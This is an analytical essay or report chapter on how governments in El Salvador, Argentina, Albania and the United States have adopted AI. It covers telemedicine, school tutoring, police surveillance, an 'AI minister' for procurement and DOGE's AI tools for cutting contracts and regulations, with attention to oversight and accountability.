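### Doctors, layoffs and a clinical trial

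The government's best argument for DoctorSV is access. It says about three million Salvadorans have chronic illnesses, many of them undiagnosed. Someone who would lose a day's wages travelling to a clinic may well prefer a telephone call. Iván Solano, president of the country's Medical College, accepts that the app may be an immediate solution for some people, but he objects to the preference it gets in budgets and supplies, and to paying for it with a loan instead of lasting public funds. Rafael Aguirre, who leads a union of social security doctors, argues that doctors who never examine a patient in person may detect complications late.

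Both men are also thinking about the rest of the health service. The government dismissed more than 7,700 health workers in 2025, including general practitioners, specialists and nurses, and unions called the dismissals illegal. In *Remember Bitcoin?*, a podcast from the Salvadoran news outlet El Faro, Ramazzini, Colón and Gressier say the government is replacing primary care staff with telemedicine. They also report wide cuts in social spending, supported by the IMF and other lenders. AI may therefore have been the reason for the dismissals or a convenient cover for them, but the difference hardly matters to patients whose clinics have lost nurses.

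Stella Aslibekyan, the epidemiologist on the broadcast, said that a clinical trial of DoctorSV was measuring how AI support affects the accuracy of doctors' diagnoses. A trial is the right design for that question. If doctors using Gemini detect more diabetes than doctors working without it, El Salvador has a good reason to give Gemini to its doctors.

But the trial can't show whether patients are better off with the app than with the staff they used to have. That would require comparing outcomes such as blood pressure, hospital admissions and deaths between districts that kept their clinics and districts that got DoctorSV instead. Aslibekyan said that El Salvador's ethics committee was supervising the trial, though El Salvador Now describes the committee as publicly unknown. An article in *The Lancet* has already recommended the programme as a model for places with few resources, although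 its benefits have not yet been demonstrated.

### Grok and the 171 schools

On 11 December 2025, Bukele and another company, Elon Musk's xAI, announced an agreement to put xAI's chatbot Grok into more than 5,000 public schools. Musk had led a cost-cutting drive in Washington earlier that year. According to the Associated Press' *El Salvador teams up with Elon Musk's xAI* (2025), the company promised more than a million students tutoring that adapts to each child's pace and level. Earlier in 2025, xAI had removed posts in which Grok appeared to praise Adolf Hitler, and Musk had said the chatbot was improving.

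In September 2026 Bukele announced results from a pilot of AI tutors in 171 public schools. Diario La Página's *Presidente Bukele resalta exitoso plan piloto educativo basado en IA* (2026) reports that the pilot had begun a little more than a year earlier and that students took PISA for Schools in June 2026. This OECD test lets individual schools compare their fifteen-year-olds with national averages in the main PISA survey. Bukele said the students' results were comparable with the averages for Sweden and Germany. He added that the programme had already grown to more than 1,000 schools and would reach every public school within 18 months.

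An outside test is much better evidence than an exam the education ministry writes and marks. If the results are as Bukele described, students in those schools did very well, and the government deserves credit for letting them take an international test. El Salvador finished near the bottom of the main PISA survey in 2022.

That low starting point makes it important to know how these schools were doing before the pilot. Diario La Página gives no earlier scores for them and mentions no comparison group, although there may have been one. If the ministry chose schools with good internet connections and keen head teachers, their students might have done well in June 2026 without an AI tutor. Comparing their scores with those of similar Salvadoran schools outside the pilot, rather than with Sweden's, could rule this out.

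Graterol reports in *Bukele apuesta por la inteligencia artificial para "transformar la educación pública"* that the pilot combined technology with teacher training, new teaching methods and monitoring of what students learned. The teacher training alone might have raised scores. Higher scores would not necessarily be due to Grok either, because the pilot began months before the agreement with xAI.

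The expansion could still produce good evidence. If the ministry drew lots to decide which schools got tutors first, researchers could compare those schools with the ones still waiting. They would have to do this soon, before the programme reaches every school.

### What ANIA can do

El Salvador already had an AI authority when Bukele made the agreement with xAI. On 26 February 2025, the Assembly passed an AI law proposed by the president, the *Ley de Fomento a Inteligencia Artificial y Tecnologías* (Asamblea Legislativa de El Salvador, 2025). The law created the National Artificial Intelligence Agency (ANIA in Spanish). Under the law, ANIA's main task is to promote the development and use of AI. It also supervises compliance, runs a national register of AI projects, sets safety criteria and helps public institutions adopt AI.

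ANIA was originally part of the Presidency, according to *El Salvador will promote Artificial Intelligence with a new law*, a summary by the law firm García & Bodán. A reform in July 2025 made it a decentralised institution with its own assets and administrative, budgetary and technical autonomy. But the president appoints its executive director, for a five-year term renewable once, and its deputy director. ANIA deals with the government through the Presidency and sends its draft budget there. It can also raise money from fees and private donations, and the article on donations does not exclude companies that ANIA supervises.

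On paper, the director has more job security than the heads of most American regulators have had since *Slaughter*. Only the president can dismiss him, and he must hold a hearing and cite a cause listed in the law, such as a conflict of interest or a serious and proven failure of duty. But the president also judges whether the cause applies, and a director who challenged his dismissal would need judges willing to rule against Bukele.

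Nobody has tested this protection. The first director, Mario José Flamenco Rivas, took office in June 2025 and resigned on 1 July 2026, about four years early, to work on energy and infrastructure. *Renuncia el director de la Agencia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (Periódico Equilibrium, 2026) quotes him as saying that the new job would help turn Bukele's vision into a lasting reality. He may simply have preferred the new job, but his statement suggests that he did not see himself as a check on the president.

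The law protects companies that register and comply with technical standards. Research in a test environment creates no liability, even when it goes wrong, as long as the system hasn't been released commercially and doesn't directly affect users' rights. Developers and operators who made reasonable efforts to meet the standards aren't responsible when other people misuse their tools. This could protect a company whose chatbot helped a swindler write false invoices, but probably not a hospital whose system missed a tumour in normal use, because nobody misused the system.

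To keep the protection, a company must also tell people, such as patients or loan applicants, when an AI made or influenced a decision about their access to rights or services. It must explain the decision and let them challenge it before a competent human.

### Supervision without looking inside

ANIA's own rules weaken that right and the rest of its supervision. ANIA's *Disposiciones relativas a la implementación de la inteligencia artificial y tecnologías* (2025), which Flamenco signed, require an organisation that uses an AI system to register it when it is the main factor in certain decisions, such as diagnosing patients, approving loans, granting government benefits and grading students at scale. A company that only supplies a general-purpose model does not have to register it.

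DoctorSV and Grok might both escape registration under these rules. A doctor makes the diagnosis in DoctorSV, so the government could argue that the AI isn't the main factor, although that is harder to argue for an AI that orders tests and classifies patients. Grok is probably outside the rules if it explains fractions but awards no grades. Even if both systems needed registration, whichever body runs them, presumably part of the same government, would have to register them. Google and xAI wouldn't have to do so merely for supplying the models.

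ANIA may ask for a general description of a registered system, performance figures and statements of compliance. It cannot demand source code, model weights or raw training data, or order an outside audit of them. Its inspectors are supposed to confirm that safeguards exist rather than examine in detail whether they work. An organisation that breaks the rules first gets guidance and at least sixty days to fix the problem, then a formal notice with technical help, then an order. ANIA refers only serious and repeated violations to other authorities, though it can act at once against a clear and imminent danger.

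The law still gives people the right to challenge a decision before a human, but ANIA's rules offer only non-binding advice on how human review should work. The rules also require that people be notified of automated decisions, but they exempt AI that supports policing or national security from this duty. This is a large exception in El Salvador, where a state of emergency has been in force since 2022 and critics accuse the government of using spyware to track journalists.

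There are reasons for a light approach. A new agency in a small country may have few people who can make sense of a model's weights, and companies might stay away if they had to hand over trade secrets. The rules also accept international certification, so ANIA doesn't have to repeat work that better-equipped bodies have done. But a regulator that can't look inside a system or order an audit of its inner workings depends heavily on what the supplier chooses to reveal, which would be a serious weakness in an authority over the most advanced AI.

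### The September 2026 decree

In July 2026, ANIA appointed Ginger Luckey Gaetz, the wife of the former Republican congressman Matt Gaetz, as an adviser to build alliances with American technology companies and universities, according to Dinero's *ANIA Adds Ginger Luckey Gaetz as Strategic Advisor*. In August it appointed another adviser, the roboticist Manuel Cardona, who has more than 150 academic publications. El Salvador in English's *ANIA Appoints Robotics and AI Expert Manuel Cardona* (2026) lists his tasks as developing national AI infrastructure, automation and training, and says that ANIA is considering a "Free Robot Zone". A bill described in Dinero's *Deputies Support Robotic Technology Law to Promote Innovation and Development* would also make ANIA the authority for robotics.

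In September the Assembly approved another decree proposed by Bukele, this one giving ANIA influence over public money. It creates a category of "National Project" for AI and robotics, covering research, software, data centres and other infrastructure. As Alegria reports in *Proyectos de IA tendrán contratación directa en El Salvador* (2026), ANIA decides by resolution which projects qualify. The government can then choose a supplier directly under certain conditions. The decree also makes it easier to hire foreign specialists and complete some official procedures. Projects already under way can qualify.

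Direct contracting can save months, because a ministry that wants a data centre doesn't have to invite bids, compare them and deal with a loser's appeal. But open bidding shows the public what rival suppliers would have charged. Without it, a minister who overpays or gives the contract to a friend is harder to catch.

The decree puts ANIA in an awkward position because the agency promotes or coordinates the projects, decides which of them get special treatment and supervises compliance with the AI law. Suppose it gives National Project status to a data centre that it helped to plan, and the operator then mishandles personal data. To act against the operator, ANIA would have to admit that one of its own projects had gone wrong. Many countries separate promoters from regulators for this reason, but El Salvador has combined them in one agency.

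### Speed and consent

The government sees these arrangements as an advantage over slower countries. Vice President Félix Ulloa told a United Nations meeting in Geneva in July 2026 that the challenge was to build frameworks in which people could trust technology, not to slow it down. In the Presidencia de El Salvador's *El Salvador traza ruta hacia el futuro con IA* (2026), he also promises transparency and respect for human rights.

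Bukele has moved fast. DoctorSV began managing chronic illness five months after its launch, and AI tutoring spread from 171 schools to more than 1,000 in little over a year. In many democracies, signing a single contract of that size would take longer. If the tutors work, children in poor districts will have benefited from getting them sooner.

Bukele can also point to the 2024 election, though voters then were thinking mainly of his campaign against the gangs. He himself presents health as the next field in which El Salvador could become known around the world, as it has for security. Leonel Herrera, writing in Diario Co Latino's *Economía e IA* (2026), thinks the president has lost touch with what people need, citing a consumer organisation's finding that 41.7 per cent of Salvadorans have trouble feeding themselves for lack of money. This is a fair complaint about priorities, but a poor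 country can reasonably spend money on teaching and medicine, and tutoring isn't a luxury for a child whose school lacks a mathematics teacher.

Secrecy is harder for the government to defend. A voter can like DoctorSV and still have no view on whether Google should keep her medical history, because she hasn't seen the terms. The 2024 vote gave Bukele authority to make such agreements, but it can't count as approval of clauses the public has never seen.

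### Testing a body built to promote

The test for capture is whether a body has abandoned its legal purpose. This test works poorly for ANIA, because its purpose is to promote AI and helping Bukele's projects is a lawful way to do that. Its decisions on National Projects could be better evidence. If ANIA gave that status to a company close to the president and refused it to an equally good competitor, it would be serving some purpose other than promotion.

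There is little sign so far that ANIA's findings can displease the ruler. It supervises compliance while the government is putting AI into hospitals and schools, so it has had plenty of opportunity to find fault. If it has published a finding that embarrassed Bukele, the finding has attracted very little attention. Perhaps everything is in order, but outsiders would struggle to check. The law requires an annual account of ANIA's work and "maximum publicity" for its activities, yet according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), ANIA was operating in August 2026 with Instagram and Facebook pages but no website.

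ANIA was never independent, so it would still be misleading to call it captured. The president proposed the law, chose the director and received the agency's budget from the start. Hungary's Media Council began in a similar way, except that its main job was to regulate. Elected governments commonly run agencies to promote industries, such as tourist boards, and don't expect them to criticise those industries. ANIA is a problem because the same people also have to protect patients and students from the systems they promote.

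ANIA is useful but limited evidence of what a populist would do with an AGI authority. It shows that a populist may create an expert body for AI without being pressed to restrain the technology, if the body can bring in investment and speed up his projects. But ANIA has never had the power to refuse a licence to an advanced model, and Bukele has never faced an AI regulator that someone else appointed. The constitutional court is a closer parallel, since its judges could overrule him and did not owe him their positions. In 2021 his party dismissed those judges but kept the court.

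## Argentina and Albania: an AI security unit and an AI minister, 2024–2026

Javier Milei became president of Argentina in December 2023 with fewer than a sixth of the seats in the lower house, so, unlike Bukele, he could not rely on the legislature. He is an economist who blames the country's decline on "the caste", his name for politicians and others who live off the state, and he says he knows the cure from economics. Like Correa, he therefore makes both technopopulist claims, but he wants a far smaller state than Correa built. In June 2024 he told an interviewer that he was a mole destroying the state from within, but the next month his government created a police unit for artificial intelligence.

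### An AI unit for the Argentine police

The security minister, Patricia Bullrich, created the unit by ministerial resolution, which needs no vote in Congress. The resolution, published in the official gazette (Boletín Oficial, 2024), places the unit in the ministry's cybercrime directorate. According to El Cronista (2024), its specialists would come from the four federal security forces and the prison service, so Bullrich was mostly reorganising people she already had.

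World Law Group's *Argentina creates the Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security* (2024) lists the unit's tasks. They include patrolling open social networks, websites and the dark web for crimes and offenders, using facial recognition to find wanted people in live camera footage, and building profiles of suspects from large collections of data. The unit is also supposed to predict crimes from records of past ones, scan social media for threats, the movements of criminal groups and signs of coming unrest, and use robots to defuse bombs.

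Crime is hard to predict from police records because they reflect where the police have looked as well as where crimes happen. If officers have patrolled one poor district heavily for years, its records will contain more offences. A model trained on those records will predict more crime there, so the police will send more patrols and find more offences.

In August 2024, Amnesty International Argentina, Access Now, the human rights centre CELS and four other groups demanded information about the unit from Bullrich, in CELS's *Solicitud de acceso a la información pública* (2024). Amnesty had warned that people who think the police are watching them online will censor themselves. In 2022, a judge had suspended the city of Buenos Aires's facial recognition system after evidence emerged that officials had looked up people who weren't wanted for anything, including politicians and activists.

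Some of the government's allies in Congress also objected. El Cronista's report on their complaints includes a warning that the aims of rules are less transparent when the legislature isn't involved in making them. A lower-house proposal, Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Proyecto de resolución* (2024), asked the government for a detailed account of the unit's aims and functions. Biasi, Schlotthauer and colleagues (2024), in *Proyecto de ley*, proposed annulling the resolution that created the unit, but they were five left-wing deputies in a chamber of 257.

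The official in charge, Santiago González Bellengeri, told La Nación (*Cómo funcionará la plataforma de ciberpatrullaje que anunció Patricia Bullrich*, 2024) that AI would improve procedures the police were already using. This is partly true, since the Ministerio de Seguridad had issued rules for online patrols two months earlier in *Resolución 428/2024* (2024). Riquert's legal analysis, *Libertad vs. seguridad*, discusses the limits those rules set. But software can follow everyone who posts about a march, while an officer reading public posts can follow only a few dozen people, so rules written for officers may not restrain the software much.

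The ministry has since publicised the unit's powers far more than its results, and outsiders don't know which algorithms it uses, whether it has predicted a crime or whom it has profiled. It may be watching a great many people, or it may be a few officers doing much less than its title suggests. Meanwhile, police powers have grown. In June 2025 Milei changed the Federal Police's statute by decree so that officers could patrol public parts of the internet without a judge's permission.

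### Why a libertarian builds a police unit

Milei calls himself an anarchist in theory but in practice supports a minimal state, which keeps the police, the courts and the army. He cut the number of ministries from 18 to 9 on taking office, which on this view is consistent with giving the police better tools.

His economic programme also gave him a practical reason. Deep spending cuts bring people onto the streets, and in December 2023, days after the government took office, Bullrich issued a protocol for clearing protesters who block roads. A government that expects a lot of unrest benefits from a unit that can predict it from social media. The unit also needed no new law, and it cost little because its staff were already on the payroll.

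Milei thus fits Edward Knudsen's observation that populists strengthen the parts of the state that serve them while weakening the rest. He would probably dislike an AI authority that licensed companies, but could find uses for one that helped the police or the army.

### Data centres and deregulation

Milei's government mostly wants AI companies as investors. He toured Silicon Valley in 2024 and met the heads of OpenAI, Google, Apple and Meta. In October 2025, OpenAI and an energy company, Sur Energy, signed a letter of intent for a data centre in Patagonia that could cost up to 25 billion dollars. The letter does not commit them to build it. The project would use an investment scheme, passed by Congress in 2024, that offers large investors tax breaks and stable rules for thirty years. While Bukele buys services from Google and xAI for El Salvador's schools and clinics, Milei offers companies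 cheap energy, cold weather and a promise that later governments will not interfere with them.

With a promise like that, a populist can limit a future regulator before anyone has proposed one. If a company has a thirty-year guarantee of stable rules, a new Argentine AI authority might have to fight the company in arbitration before imposing costly safety requirements.

There is much less evidence of AI in Milei's campaign against regulation. In July 2024 he created a ministry of deregulation, led by the economist Federico Sturzenegger, that has repealed or rewritten many rules. Sturzenegger and a team of lawyers and economists had been collecting rules to repeal since before Milei took office, and the cuts would probably have been much the same without chatbots. Washington's use of AI to find rules to repeal is much better documented.

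### What Diella does in a tender

In Albania, Prime Minister Edi Rama gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister. Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped citizens use government services online. On 11 September 2025, Rama presented it to a meeting of his Socialist Party as a member of his new cabinet. The Journal reported that Diella would take all decisions on public tenders and make them "100% corruption-free".

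To buy something, an Albanian ministry writes a specification, estimates the price and publishes a tender on the state's electronic procurement system. Companies submit bids, officials check the documents and rank the offers, and a losing company can appeal. An amendment to the procurement law, *ligj nr. 16 dt. 8.2.2024* (2024), gives each tender a "passport", a set of data that includes the buyer, the purpose and the estimated value. Software could use such records to detect, for example, that one company keeps winning with bids just below the estimated price.

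But corruption often happens before or after anyone compares the bids. An official can write a specification that only a friend's company meets, and an AI that applied it would choose that company. An AI that reads bids also cannot tell whether the losers bid honestly or agreed to lose.

It is doubtful that Diella has decided any tender. In August 2026, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) described a more modest plan, in which Diella would eventually help to monitor purchases and evaluate bids, and noted that the government had not yet fully set out the details. The IT expert Besmir Semanaj told DW that there was no public evidence of an AI making decisions on its own. According to Charter97 (2026), however, analysts at the German Council on Foreign Relations thought in December 2025 that Diella had made procurement decisions more efficient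 and impartial. This was only three months after the appointment, so it is hard to see how they could have known.

On 17 November 2026 Rama announced a larger role for Diella. Ministries will stop running their own tenders and use a central purchasing body, which Scan TV says he wants agencies and local governments to join. 24 Orë's *Modeli i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026) reports that Diella will supervise the process, with more than 40 state registers available at a click. Companies will no longer have to collect paper documents to bid, according to a summary in fax.al's *Rama zgjeron "ekipin" virtual*. Kokonozi (2026) reports in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* that a second AI, called Gjoni, will soon join Diella. Fetching documents from registers is a sensible job for software and would spare small companies a lot of trouble, but it is far from making every decision.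 Rama has also said that procurement will have its own administration, presumably staffed by people.

### Who answers for the minister

Diella has no independent legal standing. Albania's constitution reserves ministerial posts for people who could stand for parliament, which software can't. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) explains that the president appointed Rama as prime minister and, in the same decree, made him responsible for the virtual minister. Parliament can question a human minister and a prosecutor can charge one, but for Diella both would have to turn to Rama.

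The National Agency for the Information Society, or AKSHI, built the system and oversees it. Anliker, of the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, reports that the agency worked with Microsoft and answers directly to Rama. Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, adds that the technology comes partly from OpenAI. The prime minister's agency therefore controls the system meant to keep his government honest. The government has said that Diella's decisions will be auditable, but an audit could show how the system treated a bid only if AKSHI supplied complete records.

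The avatar's speech to parliament in September 2025 described it as having "no personal ambitions or interests". This is true, as it is of a calculator, but the people who write its instructions may have both. In October 2025 Rama said that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 assistants, one for each Socialist member of parliament and none for the opposition. The assistants would follow debates and suggest whom to counter-attack.

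In August 2026 Rama asked Diella for its opinion of his ministers. Diella called the education minister, Mirela Kumbaro, a colleague with valuable experience in public service, a reply that Dervishi (2026), in *Çfarë mendon Diella për kolegët?*, describes as what one would expect from a member of the cabinet. The exchange was a stunt, not a real evaluation. But part of the test for capture is whether a body's findings can displease the ruler, and the compliments in Diella's published record so far don't show that its findings can.

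### The agency under investigation

In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors (SPAK) took action against eight people in a case about AKSHI's tenders. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports that they included the agency's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, and that a court put both under house arrest. Prosecutors allege that the officials worked with a criminal group to choose the winners of tenders in advance. IntelliNews, drawing on an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reports that prosecutors also allege kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes, and that authorities have ordered the seizure of more than 40 million euros in assets. Prosecutors suspected two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj, of belonging to the group, and both were wanted. Agasi has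 denied the allegations. Beqiraj's companies had received 2.1 billion lek (more than 20 million euros) from AKSHI, according to Politiko.

Prosecutors had charged the director and deputy director but had indicted nobody by August 2026. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement, but the known charges do not allege this. This story calls for particular care. Tirana Times found that false reports of a scandal around Diella were circulating weeks before the real investigation became public, and that some were traceable to a Russian television host and member of parliament.

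In the most serious allegation, prosecutors suspect that a group kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him so that he would withdraw his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Rama had promised that Diella would be immune to intimidation, which is no doubt true, but bidders can still be intimidated. An AI with access only to the procurement system could not tell whether a company withdrew an appeal because it changed its mind or because its owner feared for his life.

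The case came out of ordinary detective work. The Albanian Mechanism's *How to Spend €10 Million on Cookies and Chocolate* traces it to separate police inquiries from 2023 onwards into smuggling, an Italian drugs case, a kidnapping and AKSHI's tenders, which investigators gradually connected. Tirana Times reports that AKSHI's contractors had unusually high profits for their revenue. Software could have flagged them years earlier, but somebody outside the agency would still have had to receive the warning and act on it.

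AKSHI has kept buying despite the accusation that it rigged tenders, and in early 2026 it was preparing to hold a tender for the public procurement system, which handles tenders. Vox News' *Under the scrutiny of SPAK, AKSHI predicts 47.7 million Euros in investments* (2026) found in February that modernising this system was the largest item in the agency's plans for the year, at about 1.15 billion lek.

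In a separate case, prosecutors indicted Belinda Balluku, the deputy prime minister and infrastructure minister, for allegedly favouring bidders for a 190-million-euro tunnel and for Tirana's outer ring road. Rama dismissed her in February 2026, according to European Western Balkans' *Indicted Deputy PM Belinda Balluku dismissed by Rama* (2026). By November she faced trial for corruption and money laundering. Tirana Times' *Former Deputy PM Balluku Faces Corruption and Money Laundering Trial* (2026) says the case involves 400 million euros in public contracts.

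In a New York Times report relayed by Alfapress, the scholar Hoxhaj gave Rama's government some credit for not interfering in the investigation of AKSHI. That is fair, though SPAK's legal independence would have made interference difficult. Albania set up SPAK after a 2016 constitutional reform that the European Union and the United States strongly supported. SPAK has since pursued a former president and the Socialist mayor of Tirana, as well as Balluku. Rama promised an incorruptible machine, but human prosecutors whom he can't dismiss are the ones who have exposed corruption in his government.

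### Is Rama a populist?

Rama is not much of a populist by the definition used here. He leads one of Albania's two established parties, has been prime minister since 2013 and campaigns on joining the European Union by 2030. He can be rude about journalists and opponents, but he doesn't usually claim that a corrupt elite keeps a pure people from power, which would be hard to argue after so long in office. Koha reports that he has called Albania a "country of cousins". That attributes corruption to family ties throughout society, which a populist would be unlikely to do.

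Rama's appeal to Diella belongs to the technocratic half of technopopulism. A machine with no relatives to favour can supposedly find the right bidder without parties, committees or argument, and anyone who objects seems to be defending corruption. Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti would probably reply that this supports their theory, because even an established politician with no gift for populism has to compete on competence. But then the theory explains Rama's behaviour by the state of electoral politics, and the prediction would be the same whether or not he was a populist.

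Other conventional governments have also worked with AI companies. Britain's Labour government signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. Estonia began giving secondary school students AI tools that year, some months before Bukele announced his agreement with xAI. Bullrich's ministry cited foreign examples to justify its unit. Marval's *The Ministry of Security Creates Unit of Artificial Intelligence Applied to Security* (2024) names the United States, China, Britain, Israel, France and Singapore among them, and most of these countries did not have populist governments at the time.

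Governments therefore don't need to be populist to bring AI into the state, and on this evidence populism doesn't predict especially well which ones will. It may have more to do with how they bring AI in. Britain published the text of its agreements, whereas El Salvador keeps its terms with Google secret, and Milei's ministry has disclosed little about its police unit. But Albania, whose leader isn't a populist, has put an AI in the cabinet without explaining its powers. Weak parliaments and powerful executives could explain the secrecy in all three countries, and populists often govern where parliaments are already weak or work to weaken them. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to compare populist and conventional governments with similar courts and legislatures, and to choose them before knowing what each had done with AI.

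Such a comparison should include routine projects as well as famous ones. Brazil's federal auditors have for years used a program called Alice that reads tender notices and flags suspicious ones for a human to examine. No president gave Alice the title of minister, and the auditors used it under the conventional Michel Temer, the populist Jair Bolsonaro and then Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva.

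## The US Department of Government Efficiency, 2025–2026

In 2025 Donald Trump's administration let a small group of engineers, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), use AI to help decide which contracts, regulations and grants to end. This gave AI a bigger role than Brazil's auditors give Alice. Trump had promised during his 2024 campaign to create such a body and to give a leading role in it to Elon Musk, the campaign's largest donor.

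### A department in name only

Only Congress can create a federal department, so Trump took over an existing office, the U.S. Digital Service, which had helped agencies improve their technology since 2014. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in the White House, he signed Executive Order 14158, which renamed it the U.S. DOGE Service and moved it out of the budget office, making it a separate part of the Executive Office of the President. *DOGE* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, describes the rest of the structure. The order created a temporary organisation inside the service, due to end on 4 July 2026, and told agency heads to set up their own DOGE teams. Some people held several jobs at once, including a DOGE Service volunteer who also had positions in four departments.

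DOGE's formal role was mostly advisory. Agency heads kept the legal power to cancel contracts and dismiss employees, though further orders that February required them to work with their DOGE teams on hiring plans, repealing rules, and ending contracts and grants. They could in theory refuse DOGE's advice, but that meant refusing people who appeared to speak for the president.

Musk's position was ambiguous. He was a senior adviser in the White House and a "special government employee", a temporary status that allows up to 130 days of work in a year. Officials said he held no post in the DOGE Service, yet Trump said in February that Musk led the whole effort. Amy Gleason became the service's acting administrator that month, and a DOGE official testified that she alone had authority over its other employees. The budget director, Russell Vought, later told Congress that Steve Davis, a longtime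 Musk associate, had led it. The ambiguity was legally useful because someone who wields major government powers in his own right needs a formal appointment, and often the Senate's approval, while an adviser needs neither.

### Payments, personnel and USAID

DOGE began with the systems that other agencies depend on. Most federal agencies pay their bills through a Treasury bureau, which forwards their approved payment instructions to the Federal Reserve. People who can read the bureau's systems can see where much of the government's money goes. If they can also hold up payments, they can overrule an agency without taking control of it.

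The Treasury's DOGE team aimed to improve the payment process and to flag foreign aid payments for the State Department to review, according to GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026). Government Executive (2026) reports that a senior Treasury official who refused to provide access lost his job, and that a member of the DOGE team took on the duties of the department's fiscal assistant secretary. For a short time early in 2025, another member could view and copy data in three payment systems. The Treasury bureau that runs the systems also mistakenly let him create, change and delete data in one of them, though GAO found no evidence that he altered anything. He sent payment information, unencrypted and without approval, to a DOGE team at another agency. The bureau was partly to blame, because it had fully put in place only five of the fourteen security controls that GAO checked.

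The government's personnel office, another early target, emailed almost every civilian employee on 28 January, offering to keep paying them until September if they resigned. The subject line was "Fork in the Road", which Musk had used for a similar message at Twitter. About 75,000 people accepted, roughly 3 per cent of the workforce and fewer than the White House had wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s DOGE to Lead White House Purge of Federal Regulations*.

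USAID, the foreign aid agency, lost far more. Trump had paused most foreign aid on his first day. Over the first weekend in February, DOGE staff demanded entry to the agency's secure systems, and the administration suspended two security officials who tried to stop them. Musk posted that he had spent the weekend feeding USAID "into the wood chipper". Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, became USAID's acting head, and on 10 March he announced that he had cancelled 83 per cent of its programmes. On 1 July the State Department, which is closer to the president, took over the small part of the agency's work that remained, completing its abolition.

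Congress had recognised USAID as a separate agency in a 1998 law, so critics argued that only Congress could close it. In March 2025 a federal judge in Maryland found that Musk and DOGE had probably violated the Constitution, partly because Musk seemed to have used the powers of an office he didn't hold. An appeals court suspended the judge's order ten days later. By then most of the agency's programmes had ended and its staff were leaving, so the order couldn't easily have restored the agency even if it had survived.

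### Musk leaves and DOGE fades

Musk left at the end of May 2025, when his 130 days were nearly over. *Difficulties Documenting DOGE* (2026), an editor's column in a journal for librarians who handle government documents, traces the date to a press conference and says no formal record of it is known. Davis left the same month. Within days of leaving, Musk was publicly quarrelling with Trump over a budget bill that Musk said would increase the deficit.

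That November Scott Kupor, the head of the personnel office, told Reuters that DOGE no longer existed as a centralised body. The administration's line was that "the principles remain alive", according to a headline at PBS News' *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (2026). Williams (2026), in *DOGE's official July 4 expiration date leaves a lasting legacy*, also dates the real shutdown to late 2025, and the official one to July 2026. The expiry date applied only to the temporary organisation. The wider DOGE Service, which had absorbed the old Digital Service, could legally continue, although the president's proposed budget gave it no money. The budget office said there would be no closing report on savings or job cuts, according to WTOP News' *DOGE won’t get a closing report detailing savings or workforce cuts* (2026).

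GAO identified 206 people who had worked for DOGE from within the president's office. At least 128 of them had left those jobs by the end of January 2026. The count omits people who worked only in agencies, so DOGE's total staff was larger. Some of those who stayed in government had moved onto an agency's payroll. Others had gone to the White House, where their tasks included advising on political appointments and helping the National Design Studio, which redesigns government websites.

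It is harder to say where the data went. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that auditors examined six agencies but could not establish how much access DOGE had or whether its staff had followed security rules. Two of the agencies disputed GAO's right to investigate. The one reassuring result, GAO's *National Labor Relations Board Detailees Did Not Access IT Systems* (2026), covers only 16 April to 25 July 2025, whereas a whistleblower at the board had alleged that data left its systems in March.

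### Contracts at Veterans Affairs

The Department of Veterans Affairs runs about 170 hospitals and had some 76,000 contracts to review. In March 2025 DOGE sent it Sahil Lavingia, a software entrepreneur with no experience of health care or government. He wrote a program, with AI's help, to find contracts the department could do without, and finished it on his second day. In June ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, obtained the program and the list it produced.

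The program gave an AI model roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract. It told the model to extract the contract number and total value, and to label the contract "munchable" unless it directly supported patient care. The program used old OpenAI models that the department already had. Lavingia put the munchable contracts at the top of a list and gave the list to the department's staff.

The opening pages of a contract often contain little more than a summary, and the instruction did not explain how a hospital works or which services the law requires. The model marked part of the department's purchasing system as munchable. According to a companion article by ProPublica, it also marked the internet connection. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The correct values were available in public databases, so the program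 did not need a model to find them.

Lavingia said that people made every final decision and that staff corrected the false values. The department said its contracting experts and senior officials reviewed each case several times. But employees told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the decisions, and in an earlier round of cuts some had been given only hours to defend a contract in 255 characters or fewer. ProPublica confirmed that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of the more than 2,000 contracts on the list, including one to maintain a gene sequencing machine used in cancer research. The AI may not have been the reason, since the department was cancelling hundreds of contracts anyway.

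No court is known to have ruled on the program, but ProPublica later reported that two senators had asked the department's inspector general to investigate the cancellations. Lavingia was unusually open about his work. He published the code with Musk's permission and said he would never recommend that anyone simply follow its output. DOGE dismissed him after he gave a magazine interview.

### Regulations at the housing department

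A DOGE presentation from July 2025 describes an AI tool that would examine about 200,000 federal regulations and mark around 100,000 for removal. Public Citizen's *WaPo* quotes the Washington Post's account of the presentation, including a claim that the tool had already written "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees banks and lenders. DOGE aimed to remove half of all federal regulations by January 2026, but there is no sign that the government came close.

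The Department of Housing and Urban Development used a version called SweetREX. The AI read the department's regulations section by section, assessed whether a statute required each one, and recommended keeping it, deleting it or deleting part of it. FedScoop reports that lawyers were to review the recommendations and staff were to make the final decisions. According to the reviewer instructions in HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), each section had its own row in a spreadsheet, and staff could correct the AI only in the yellow cells. They explained each change there as they would to a colleague, and a language model worked it into the draft of the official notice. For a major revision or an addition, they had to edit the draft notice themselves, because the spreadsheet was for deletions.

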